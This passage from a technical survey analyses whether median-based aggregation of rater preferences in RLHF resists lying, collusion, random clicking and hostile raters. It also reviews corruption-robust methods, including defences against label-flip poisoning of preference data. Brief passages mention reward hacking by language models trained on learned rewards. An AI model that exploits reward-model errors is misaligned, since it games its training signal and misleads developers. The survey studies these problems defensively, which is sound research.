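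The confidence sets are long and thin, and the set for each of the 100 raters can include both (−0.1, 1.1) and (1.1, −0.1). The worst median comes from assigning the first vector to 50 raters and the second to the other 50. Counting the dissenter, 51 of the 101 raters then have −0.1 on each feature, so the median is (−0.1, −0.1) and the policy (1, 1) scores −0.2. No policy scores above zero, and the neutral policy scores exactly zero, so the rule sets both features to 0. The average welfare of (1, 1) is 0.99, and all of it is lost because one person in 101 mildly dislikes both features.

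More labels don't fix this if the two features move together closely enough. The label term shrinks to zero as labels are added, and the rater term can't account for the loss, because the median and the mean almost agree. Theorem 4.2 therefore needs a condition on the comparisons beyond good coverage of the best policy. Under the replacement bound, the developer has to separately cover every feature the best policy uses.

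### Counting raters and labels

The counts below, for the ten-feature example, are the ones needed to bring each term to 0.1. They are calculated from the bounds and are not figures from the paper. The first three rows set all constants and logarithms to 1.

| Basis of the count | Raters | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound, one rater | 1 | 100,000 |
| Published bound, many raters | 1,000 | 100,000,000,000 |
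| Replacement bound | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Separate interval for each weight, constants included | 1,000 | 33,000,000 |
| Median of estimates, normally distributed tastes, no guarantee | 1,000 | 110 |

At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 32,000 years to give 100 billion answers and about 2,800 hours to give a million. The factor 1/γ, printed as about 26 for this example, is squared, which multiplies both figures by more than 600.

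The row with separate intervals avoids 1/γ by using ordinary standard errors, which are at least 2/√m after m comparisons on a feature. With 95% probability, all 10,000 intervals contain the true weights if each extends about 4.6 standard errors to either side. Limiting the total loss relative to the exact median to 0.1 then takes 3.3 million comparisons per feature. Most of these comparisons go to features on which the median rater is almost indifferent. If every median weight is at least 0.5 in size, about 13,300 labels per rater are enough for the rule to match the exact median on every feature.

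The last row drops the worst case and the confidence sets. In a box, only the sign of the median estimate matters, so each rater only has to show which way they lean. Suppose each of 1,000 honest raters makes 11 comparisons per feature, and the weights on each feature follow a standard normal distribution. The expected welfare gap is about 0.08 in total, compared with 0.05 if the developer knew every weight exactly. Individual errors are large but mostly cancel across the group. The pessimistic rule doesn't rely on this cancellation.

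Real datasets are much closer to the last row than to the others. The PRISM dataset of 2024 records the preferences of 1,500 people over 8,011 conversations with language models, or about five conversations per person. Even if each conversation yielded ten comparisons, each person would supply about 50, spread over whatever features the responses differed in. In the example, 1,500 raters would satisfy the rater term, but 50 labels per person is about 20,000 times fewer than the replacement bound requires.

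Besides sharing a representation across raters, a developer can reduce the number of labels by using fewer features. With comparisons that test one feature at a time, the replacement bound requires n to grow with the fourth power of d, so using three features instead of ten would cut the labels required from a million to about 8,000.

### Repeated rounds and a correct answer

A developer who collects feedback continually can learn which raters to trust, but the median doesn't use that information. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a platform that asks N workers for their views in each of T rounds. A navigation service, for example, might ask which of two descriptions of a road is right, and later check the answer against traffic sensors. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform combines the reports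 into training data for a language model. Workers want as much influence as possible, measured by the total weight the platform gives them over time.

The platform's loss in a round is the squared difference between the combined report and the truth. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the worker who turned out to be most accurate. Hao and Duan prove that the regret of a median scheme grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round doesn't shrink to zero. This holds even if every worker is truthful, because the median doesn't shift weight toward the most accurate one over time.

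In one of their simulations with five workers, the best worker's reports miss the truth by up to 0.1 and the other four workers' reports miss it by 0.45 to 0.85. The median is always the report of the third-best worker, who is off by about 0.6. The median scheme's loss works out to about 0.36 more per round than the best worker's, or nearly 180 more over 500 rounds.

Hao and Duan's alternative multiplies each worker's weight after every round by 1 − α times that worker's average squared error, where α = (2/3)√(2 ln N/T) for N workers and T rounds. Workers minimise their expected squared error by reporting their true beliefs, so honesty also maximises their expected weight. The more familiar Hedge scheme shrinks weights exponentially with the error, and a worker with a strong belief can gain from exaggerating it. Hao and Duan bound their scheme's regret by 3√(T ln N/2), which is about 60 for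 five workers and 500 rounds. In the simulation, the best worker ends up with more than 90% of the total weight. If the platform's check of the truth is wrong with probability ε, the average regret per round rises by at most 2ε.

Regret in these results is measured against a correct answer, which the most accurate worker knows, so the results don't show that a median of tastes gets worse with time. Raters who disagree about how cautious a response should be have no correct answer to be checked against, and rewarding them for agreeing with an official verdict would teach them to report that verdict. The results do apply to questions of fact within RLHF, such as whether a response contains an error. A developer who can verify the answers to those questions has reason to weight raters by their record on them and to keep the median for matters of taste.

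Kleine Buening and colleagues draw a different contrast with Hao and Duan (2024), who also weighted raters by accuracy. In Hao and Duan's work, raters try to influence the estimated reward, whereas raters under the median rule care about the policy that results from it.

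## Colluding, careless and hostile raters

Strategyproofness concerns one rater at a time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove nothing about raters who agree on their answers beforehand, and two such raters can achieve gains that neither could alone.

### Trading votes

Suppose three raters have the vectors (10, −1, −1), (−1, 10, −1) and (−1, −1, 10), each feature ranges from −1 to 1, and the developer knows the vectors exactly. Every feature has one strong supporter and two mild opponents. The median amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so if the raters are honest, the rule sets every feature to −1.

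| Features set high | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 and 2 (raters 1 and 2 trade votes) | 10 | 10 | −12 | 2.67 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Raters 1 and 2 can agree to both vote for features 1 and 2, for example by answering according to (10, 1, −1) and (1, 10, −1). Each then loses 2 on the other's feature and gains 20 on their own.

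In this example, honest answers lead the median to the policy with the worst attainable average welfare. The mean reward vector is 2.67 in every entry, so the best policy sets every feature high and the worst sets every feature low. The median's policy in the 60/40 example at least suited the majority, but here all three raters would prefer the opposite policy.

Trading votes improves average welfare in this example, but it can lower it in others. With two features and rater vectors (3, −2), (−2, 3) and (−5, −5), honest answers set both features low, which gives the best attainable average of 2.67. If raters 1 and 2 trade votes, both features go high. Each trader's welfare rises from −1 to 1, but rater 3's falls from 10 to −10, and the average drops to −2.67, the lowest possible.

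Such deals are fragile, because the rule is still strategyproof for each trader. In the three-feature example, rater 1 can promise to vote for feature 2, vote against it anyway, and get 12 instead of 10. If rater 2 does the same, both are back at −8. Rater 3 can also break up the deal by offering to vote for feature 1 if rater 1 drops feature 2. Rater 1 then gets 12, and rater 3 gets −10 instead of −12. For each of the eight combinations of high and low, some pair of raters could do better by switching to a different combination. A lasting trade therefore needs partners who can check each other's answers or who expect to deal again.

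Having more raters also helps. With 333 raters of each of the three types, a feature has 333 votes and needs 500 to be set high. To get features 1 and 2 set high, 167 raters of type 1 and 167 of type 2 have to lie, which takes an organised campaign.

### Why one feature is safe from groups

A rule is group strategyproof if no group can lie together and all benefit. With exact reward vectors, the median has this property on a single feature. If the rule sets the feature low, only raters with positive weights would gain from a change. They already vote for more of the feature, so they can't add votes by lying together.

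With several features, a group can include a rater who is content with the result on one feature but will accept a worse one there in exchange for a gain on another. Members can then trade votes across features. Paying each other would have the same effect even on a single feature.

Raters can therefore trade only if they disagree about something. A group whose members want the same end of every feature gains nothing by coordinating, because they all vote that way already. Under pessimism, however, such a group can gain. In the earlier caution example, rater 1 had a weight of 0.4 and a full vote, and rater 2 abstained. If rater 1 persuades rater 2 to exaggerate, caution goes to +1 and rater 1 gains 0.4 without changing their own answers.

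The limit on group influence that Kim and colleagues propose doesn't cover vote trading either, because it applies to raters who share a favourite response, and the traders have different favourites.

### Raters who answer at random

When a rater clicks at random, the weights fitted to their choices scatter around zero. Suppose 201 of 1,001 raters do this, and the other 800 split 440 to 360 in favour of a feature. If the developer takes the median of the estimates, the random raters mostly cancel each other out. They typically favour one side by about 14 votes, far too few to overturn a lead of 80.

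The pessimistic rule does worse, because random raters mostly abstain but still count towards the total. The feature has 440 votes and needs 501, so the rule leaves it at 0. If a fifth of the raters answer at random, a side needs 62.5% of the others to win, and if half do, it can't win at all.

A pooled fit also keeps the right direction on a single feature. Swapping a random share r of the labels multiplies a mild preference by about 1 − 2r, so the fitted weight halves when r is 25% and changes sign only if r exceeds 50%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between responses, and trained two neural reward models on the result. The average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for the larger one,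 with 2 billion. These figures fall on either side of the formula's 25%. The models' accuracy in predicting choices did not follow the same curve, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the damage.

### Raters who want to do damage

Statisticians measure resistance to arbitrary reports by the breakdown point, which *RoPoLL* defines as the smallest share of reports that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. Replacing one report out of k can move a mean arbitrarily far. Doing the same to the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median requires replacing at least half of the reports, so with 101 raters both medians withstand 50 bad reports.

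Reward vectors have a maximum length, so no report can be infinitely bad, and in a box the policy depends only on signs. The breakdown point is therefore a poor guide to how many hostile raters it takes to change the policy. If 551 of 1,001 raters favour a feature and 450 oppose it, the outcome reverses when 51 supporters switch sides out of spite.

How far a hostile minority can move the median depends on how much the honest raters differ. Suppose there are many raters, and the honest raters' weights on each feature follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a share α of all raters are hostile and they all report the same extreme weight, the median moves to the point where a fraction 1/(2(1 − α)) of the honest weights lie on the side away from that extreme.

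| Hostile share | Shift of the median on one feature | Straight-line shift over ten features | Largest welfare loss over ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.01 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 3.06 | 19.3 |

The same hostile raters can push every feature at once, so the straight-line shift grows with √d. Welfare losses add up across features, so they grow in proportion to d. The last column shows the worst case, in which the honest mean on every feature is just too small to withstand the push. Extra answers from honest raters don't reduce any of these figures, because the spread comes from real differences in taste.

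In *RoPoLL*'s simulations, the geometric median's error levels off near σα√d/(1 − α), where σ is the spread of the honest reports, α is the hostile share and d is the number of features. With a hostile share of 20% and ten features, that is about 0.79σ. The paper also proves that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of σα/(1 − α), which is smaller by a factor of √d. An older method, the Tukey halfspace median, comes close to that limit but takes too long to compute when d is large. The upper bound in the theorem as printed has no term that shrinks as reports are added, so the paper's claim that its upper and lower bounds agree on how the error shrinks with more reports doesn't hold for that theorem.

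### Fitting one reward to corrupted comparisons

Other work aims to protect against bad comparisons instead of bad raters. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who can inspect all the data and alter up to a share ε of the comparisons, including the labels and the features of the responses. Mandal is also an author of the median rule.

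Their method first fits a reward vector by trimmed maximum likelihood. It drops the share ε of answers that the fitted vector explains worst, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. It then builds a confidence set and, when the data don't cover every direction well, picks a policy pessimistically over that set.

If the data cover every direction well, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε, the fraction of corrupted comparisons. Under a weaker condition tied to the target policy, it grows with d^(3/2)·√ε for single-response tasks, where d is the number of features. With ten features, 1% corrupted comparisons and all constants set to 1, this second bound is 3.2, half the largest loss that Mandal and colleagues' assumptions allow. It falls to 0.1 only if at most one comparison in 100,000 is corrupted. They ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and did not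 test a language model.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Each comparison gets its own correction term, and a penalty on the total size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. The method finds the true reward and the outliers if, among other conditions, the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 in 100,000 to 10,000 in ten million. This condition fails if a fixed 5% of raters always lie. The researchers report better robustness in experiments on robot control and text generation.

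Later methods drop the requirement that the corrupted share vanishes. *RoDiF* (2026), which fine-tunes robot controllers, assumes an upper limit on the share of wrong labels and looks for a policy that agrees with at least the remaining share. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) protect a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. For the simple policies they analyse, flipping a label changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how much the two responses' features differ. The developer can therefore calculate before training which flips would do the most damage, and remove the K comparisons with the largest differences without trying to identify which labels an attacker flipped.

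The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, but too large a K discards good data. This loss matters because the comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped are also among the most informative if honest. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured the distance between the trained policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the most influential comparisons, trimming reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, trimming plus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

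All these methods assume one true preference behind the data. If raters have different preferences, the answers that fit worst may come from a sincere minority. Trimming those answers excludes the people whose views differ most from the majority's, whether or not they are lying.

### Knowing who supplied which data

The developer can do better by recording which rater gave each answer. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies m agents who each send a batch of n observations to a server. A share α of the agents may send anything and may collude. "Byzantine" is the usual computing term for participants who can fail in arbitrary ways.

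For each agent, their method draws an interval around the agent's average. It then finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a point, and averages that group's data. The error has the order

(σ/√n)·(1/√m + α√(log m)),

where σ is the noise in a single observation. Larger batches therefore reduce the damage from hostile agents as well as the ordinary noise, because a lie large enough to matter stands out against a precise crowd. If the server had the same data without the sources, the part of the error caused by corruption would not shrink.

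Chen and colleagues make this average pessimistic by subtracting a penalty based on its error bound, as Jin and colleagues do with honest data. If fewer than a third of the agents are bad, the loss shrinks to zero as the good agents collect more data, provided enough of them have tried the actions that the target policy takes. If six of 30 agents may be bad, at least 13 must have data on each of those actions.

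The method has agents report numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and it assumes that all the good agents observe the same environment. Raters with different tastes don't meet that assumption. On the first feature of the vote-trading example, the weights are 10, −1 and −1, so the two mild opponents would form the largest agreeing group and the method would discard the strong supporter as an outlier.

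### Pooling model judges

Language models often score other models' responses in place of people, and developers sometimes average the scores of a small panel of these models. *RoPoLL* compares that average with the coordinate-wise and geometric medians. The researchers had 13 open-weight models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score up to 1,000 responses from each of three benchmarks. They formed panels of three judges and replaced each judge's score with a corrupted one at a rate of up to 50%. Each corrupted score was either all zeros, the reverse of the true score, a random choice of the lowest or highest mark for each attribute, or values far off the scale.

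When 30% of scores were random extreme marks, a panel of judges with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the geometric median, and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge had an error of 1.55. The coordinate-wise median did as well as the geometric median except on this kind of corruption. On clean data, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's. With unbiased noise instead of corrupted scores, the mean did slightly better.

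The most dramatic result is less useful, because a developer could avoid most of the error by rejecting impossible scores. With 40% of scores far off the scale, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2, but no valid score on that benchmark can be wrong by more than 4. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are also corrupt on 35% of the responses, which no median can withstand. Natural failures were much rarer. On average, the software could not read a judge's answer in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, although the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge.

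### Incentives and corruption

A corruption guarantee limits the damage from bad answers whatever their cause, including collusion, as long as the share of bad answers stays below the assumed limit. It doesn't give raters a reason to be honest. If every rater can gain by exaggerating, the share of false answers may approach 100%, and the guarantee no longer applies.

An incentive guarantee limits how many self-interested raters will want to lie, but it doesn't limit the harm from a rater who ignores their own interest, such as one paid by an outsider. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the welfare gap only when all raters are honest or all follow a weakly dominant strategy, so their theorem doesn't apply if even 5% of the raters are saboteurs.

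The geometric median withstood corrupted judges best, but one rater could triple her utility by lying to it. The coordinate-wise median resists both individual lies and hostile minorities when the developer knows the vectors exactly and the policies form a box. Under those conditions, a saboteur who wants to lower the other raters' average welfare has a linear utility like any other rater, and can do no better than cast one vote against them on each feature.

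The developer can also check whether lying raters could have changed a result. If h raters lie, for whatever reason and in whatever combination, they change the margin on a feature by at most 2h votes. If at most 50 of 1,001 raters lie, any feature decided by more than 100 votes would have had the same result had everyone been honest.

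## Applying the rule to language models

Kleine Buening and colleagues support the median rule with proofs and report no experiments. They leave non-linear rewards and restricted classes of policies to future work, and language models involve both. A developer who wants to use the rule has to choose features, find out which combinations the model can produce, decide how to train towards the median, and replace the ellipsoids.

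### Where the features come from

The developer can freeze a pretrained network, remove its last layer to get the features, as Zhu and colleagues do, and fit one weight vector per rater. This makes the reward linear by construction, but the vectors are very long. The reward model in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) produces 4,096 features. Going from ten features to 4,096 raises the replacement bound from a million labels per rater to about 3 × 10¹⁶.

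The features of an ordinary reward model may also miss what raters disagree about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial raters in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They computed 13 simple properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike each property. A pooled reward model with a separate last layer fitted to each rater predicted the raters' choices no better than the pooled model alone. When they instead learned the features from comparisons that recorded who had answered, the model correctly predicted about 70% of a new rater's choices, given ten comparisons from that rater.

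Features learned this way depend on the raters' answers, so a liar can distort them. A developer could reduce the risk by learning the features from a large crowd with no stake in the outcome, freezing them, and only then collecting comparisons from the raters who do have a stake. The bound that Barreto and colleagues prove suits the first stage because, for a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. In the second stage, however, the median rule needs each rater to answer many comparisons.

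Learned features also have no natural axes. Eldagla and colleagues fit a small set of shared reward directions and give each user a weight on each direction. They point out that we can multiply the directions by any invertible matrix, and the weights by its inverse, without changing any prediction. A coordinate-wise median of the weights would therefore depend on which of these equivalent solutions the fit happened to produce. When they need interpretable axes, they compute them from the differences between users, so a strategic rater could change the axes by lying.

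Developers can fix the axes in advance by using named attributes, such as confidence or formatting. To build each axis, they can have a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, then average the differences between the responses' features. Eldagla and colleagues did this for six attributes, using two language models with identical prompts. The average cosine between the two models' directions for the same attribute was 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement. For repetition it was −0.25, so a rater who appeared to like repetition on one version of the axis would tend to appear to dislike it on the other.

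Named attributes also overlap. In a library of eleven attributes, the directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, and the whole set spanned only about 3.5 effectively distinct directions. Comparisons can therefore hardly separate the weight a rater puts on safety from the weight they put on values, and a model can hardly change one attribute without changing the other.

### Predicting what individual raters choose

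The case for separate reward vectors depends on whether they capture real differences between people. The developers of LoRe, one of the shared-representation methods described earlier, had reported high accuracies, but Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. With the bug fixed, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their figures.

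Eldagla and colleagues split each user's vector into a shared part and a personal part, and measure what the personal part adds. They ran this method on artificial users and on two datasets of real people, PRISM and Community Alignment. Community Alignment comes from a study of 15,000 participants in five countries.

| Whose choices | Accuracy of one shared reward | Accuracy of a reward for each user |
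|---|---|---|
| Artificial users with different tastes | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, with two opposing artificial preferences added | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment, 200 real users | 67% | 67% |

For the real users, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even among the 37 who had answered at least 250 comparisons. The whole improvement over the pretrained reward model's 64% therefore came from the shared part. The personal parts also gave no reliable improvement on unmodified PRISM data, though most people there gave few answers. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real individual preferences may be weaker than the artificial ones or may take a form their method can't represent.

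Other work suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a written rubric defines each user's preferences, finds that reward models without access to the user's profile reach 70–75% accuracy. A model given the rubric reaches 98–99%, which is unsurprising because the rubric defines the right answer. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trains a reasoning model to judge responses for a particular person from limited personal data. It reports accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for one ordinary reward model. But a model that reasons in text about a person's tastes produces no weight vector, so the developer can't take a coordinate-wise median.

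These results also matter for incentives, because a liar who consistently answers according to one extreme preference vector resembles the artificial users, whose tastes the method detects easily, more than the real users. Under the pessimistic rule, most honest raters would then abstain, exaggerators would get full votes, and most features would stay at their defaults.

### Features that cannot move independently

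The rectangle condition requires a model that can be as brief as possible and as complete as possible at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out which feature averages a system can achieve when it picks between two given responses to each prompt. These averages form a zonotope, a shape made by adding up line segments. Each prompt contributes one segment, parallel to the difference between the two responses' features. The zonotope is a box only if the two responses to every prompt differ in a single feature.

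For example, suppose the two responses differ by (1, −1) in brevity and completeness on half of the prompts, and by (1, 0) on the other half. Compared with picking at random, the system can raise average brevity by at most 0.5, and completeness then falls by 0.25. If it instead raises completeness by the maximum of 0.25, brevity can't rise.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a different rule is strategyproof for this shape. For each prompt, the developer uses each rater's vector to predict which response that rater prefers, then takes a majority vote. A rater who reports an honest vector gets a vote for their preferred response on every prompt, so lying can't help them. In the earlier example with responses A and B, A wins by the same majority as it did after the change of features.

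This is probably a better starting point for language models than the median of weights, since it doesn't need a box. But it limits the system to two candidates per prompt, because with three or more the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again rules out most voting rules. The guarantee also assumes that the vectors are exact and that the developer trains only a linear layer on frozen features. If training changes the features, the guarantee holds only approximately.

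Training can also fail to produce a combination of features even when that combination is possible. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) trains language models on a reward for correct answers plus a second reward. When the second reward favoured negative answers, adding the two made correctness collapse in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Those two rewards do conflict whenever the correct answer isn't negative. But a reward for brevity, which is often compatible with correctness, also led to unstable shortcuts. The paper's remedy anchors training on correctness and keeps accuracy close to that of a model trained on correctness alone. A vote on each feature gives no feature this priority, so the developer would have to decide before the vote that correctness comes first.

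### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point, called the reference model, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. In the proof that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, they remark that it would only add "notational burden". Omitting it is reasonable for that counterexample, because a small penalty hardly changes the policy, but not for the median rule's protection, which relies on the policy depending only on the sign of each median.

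Suppose one feature has an average z between −1 and 1, the penalty is z²/2, and three raters have the weights −1, 0.2 and 1. For a median weight m, the developer maximises mz − z²/2, which gives z = m. With this penalty, the size of the median determines how far the feature moves.

| | All honest | Middle rater reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported weights | −1, 0.2, 1 | −1, 5, 1 |
| Median, and resulting z | 0.2 | 1 |
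| Middle rater's utility, 0.2z | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The same minus the penalty, 0.2z − z²/2 | 0.02 | −0.30 |

The middle rater gains 0.16 by exaggerating. The developer knows every reported weight exactly, so more labels would not remove the gain. More raters would shrink it, because one rater can move the median only as far as the next rater's weight. With 1,001 raters whose weights follow a standard normal distribution, that distance is typically about 0.0025. But exaggerating never makes a rater worse off here, and if all raters do it, the median goes to one end of the scale and the penalty no longer moderates the result.

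If the raters themselves bear the penalty, the last row of the table applies and the lie lowers the middle rater's utility by 0.32. Each rater's utility then peaks at their own weight, so preferences are single-peaked and, by Moulin's theorem, the median is strategyproof again. Raters might bear the penalty if it stands for something they care about, such as text becoming less coherent as the model drifts. But they would have to care about it exactly as much as the developer assumes. If the middle rater feels only half the penalty, their utility peaks at 0.4, and reporting 0.4 instead of 0.2 raises it by 0.01.

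The quadratic penalty is a special case of the KL penalty. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(score/τ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a feature is normally distributed with variance v under the reference model, shifting its average by z has a penalty of τz²/(2v), and the best shift is mv/τ. Features that vary little in the reference model therefore move little, even if the raters care about them a lot. The example above is the case v = τ.

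When features are correlated, the penalty also gives raters a reason to report the wrong sign. Suppose that under the reference model directness and caution each have a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.5, and τ is 1. Lowering the median weight on directness by 1 then lowers average directness by 1 and raises average caution by 0.5. A rater whose true weights are 0.1 on directness and 1 on caution loses 0.1 and gains 0.5, and so benefits from pretending to dislike directness.

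The developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by passing only the sign of each median to the training step, with a fixed strength chosen in advance. In the three-rater example, a strength of 0.5 gives z = 0.5 no matter how strongly the middle rater claims to feel. This works when the features are independent under the reference model on every prompt, but if they are correlated, a rater can still gain by reversing a sign.

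### Pessimism with neural rewards

For a neural reward model, there is no practical formula for the ellipsoid of plausible rewards. One substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random starts or different samples of the data. The developer scores a response by its lowest score in the group, or by the average minus a multiple of the spread. *HARVE* (2026) cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", the tendency of training to exploit errors in the reward model. Models trained on the same data can share errors, and the developer can then mistake their agreement for certainty.

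Ensembles take little compute when the features are frozen and each rater has a linear reward. The likelihood then has a single best vector, which training would reach from any random start, so the developer has to refit each vector to resampled comparisons to get different ones. The lowest and highest weights in the ensemble give an interval for each feature, and the earlier closed form applies.

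These intervals, which run from the smallest to the largest of M resampled weights, are much less reliable than they may look. If the errors are normal and resampling reproduces them correctly, the true weight is equally likely to take any place in the ordering of itself and the resampled weights, so it falls outside the interval with probability 2/(M + 1). For an ensemble of five, that is a third. With 11 raters and ten features, making all the intervals hold at once with 95% probability would take about 4,400 members per rater. It takes far less computation to estimate a standard error from a few dozen members and extend the interval 3.5 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

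Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model instead. Their method, called PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and then solves

min over r of { max over π of [V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref)] + β·L(r) }.

Here V_r(π) is the average reward of policy π under the reward model r, π_ref is a reference policy, and L(r) measures how badly r explains the raters' comparisons. Training lowers the reward model's score for whichever policy exploits it best, while β limits how far the reward model can depart from the data. The inner maximum normally requires training a new policy at every step. PET avoids this by considering only policies that draw n responses from a starting model and keep the one with the highest score. For any reward model, the best such policy is the one that uses that reward model to score the responses.

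Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising online posts, using a language model with about a billion parameters. A larger model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary, with the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward used for training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
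|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, training on the ordinary reward produced a very poor model, while training on the pessimistic reward produced a good one that had moved far from its starting point. This model beat ordinary training with a penalty by only 0.6 points. When Xu and colleagues picked the best of n sampled responses instead of training a policy, pessimism raised the win rate by 2.6 to 9.8 points, depending on n. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3% against 95.0% for the best alternative.

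The most useful part of this result for the median rule is that the KL penalty may be unnecessary, since the penalty gives raters a reason to exaggerate even with exact vectors. But the evidence comes from two tasks, small models and a single pooled reward. Pessimism also gives raters a separate reason to exaggerate, as rater 2 did in the caution example.

Xu and colleagues prove that their policy's loss relative to any best-of-n policy that the data cover shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward and that training solves the minimisation exactly. It doesn't account for what a rater could gain by lying. The published incentive bound relies on ellipsoids that contain each rater's true reward with a known probability and whose width the rater can't affect. Neither PET nor an ensemble provides a set with these properties.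 *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) adds uncertainty to per-user rewards, but it does so to personalise responses, not to limit manipulation.

Another difficulty is that fully neural rewards for different raters have no shared features, so the developer can only take the median of the raters' scores for each response. This amounts to giving every response its own feature, so the reachable set, like the earlier triangle of three responses, is not a box.

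The scores also have no common zero, because comparisons reveal only differences. Suppose three raters score responses A and B as (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The medians are 0 and 0.5, so B wins. Adding 2 to both of the second rater's scores changes none of her comparisons, but the medians become 2 and 0.5, so A wins. The developer can set a common zero by subtracting the score of a reference response, much as PET subtracts the reference policy's value, but the choice of reference influences which response wins.

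### Testing the rule

Nobody appears to have published an implementation or a simulation of the pessimistic median rule with strategic raters. Hao and Duan come closest, applying their scheme to fine-tuning language models, with GPT-2 as an example, and comparing it with the median scheme described earlier. However, the workers in their setup want influence rather than a particular policy.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use real preferences but don't model raters who lie. They fit a vector of 15 weights to each of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset and compute everyone's welfare under several rules. Random dictatorship, their main strategyproof rule, loses only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare on that dataset and three others. They don't test a median. They also treat the fitted vectors as people's true preferences. The results of Eldagla and colleagues give some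 reason to doubt this, although they concern a different set of features.

A useful first experiment needs no human raters or language-model training. Barreto and colleagues' setup already has 13 features that a program can compute exactly and a test set of 985 prompts, each with 40 responses from existing models. The developer would give 11 artificial raters normally distributed weights on these features, because raters who only like or dislike a feature lack the mild preferences that make exaggeration worthwhile. The raters would answer with Bradley-Terry-Luce noise, and the policy would pick the response with the highest combined score for each prompt.

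One rater would then try many false vectors, including exaggerated weights and reversed signs, while the others answered honestly. For each lie, the developer would record the change in that rater's true utility and in average welfare. The test should compare at least the mean of the fitted vectors, their plain median and the pessimistic median with separate intervals. Each group of raters requires only 11 small regressions, so an ordinary computer could repeat the test for thousands of groups. The gain from the best lie found is a lower limit on what a rater can gain by lying.

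The developer could use the same responses to check the rectangle condition directly. With 13 features, there are 8,192 combinations of high and low. For each combination, the developer can pick the responses that come closest to it and measure how far the feature averages fall short of their separate limits. This takes about 320 million simple score calculations.

The theory predicts that the median will not remove the gain from lying here, because the features can't move freely. Comparing the gain under the median with the gain under the mean would indicate whether the rule is worth the loss in welfare. Choosing at random in proportion to exp(score/τ), instead of taking the highest score, would add the effect of a KL penalty. Replacing the 13 computed features with learned ones would show how much a liar can distort the features themselves.

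Experiments with artificial liars can show how much a rater could gain by lying, but not whether people would notice the opportunity. To test this, a developer could pay half of its human raters according to how the finished model behaves, pay the other half a flat fee, and compare the vectors fitted to each half's ratings.
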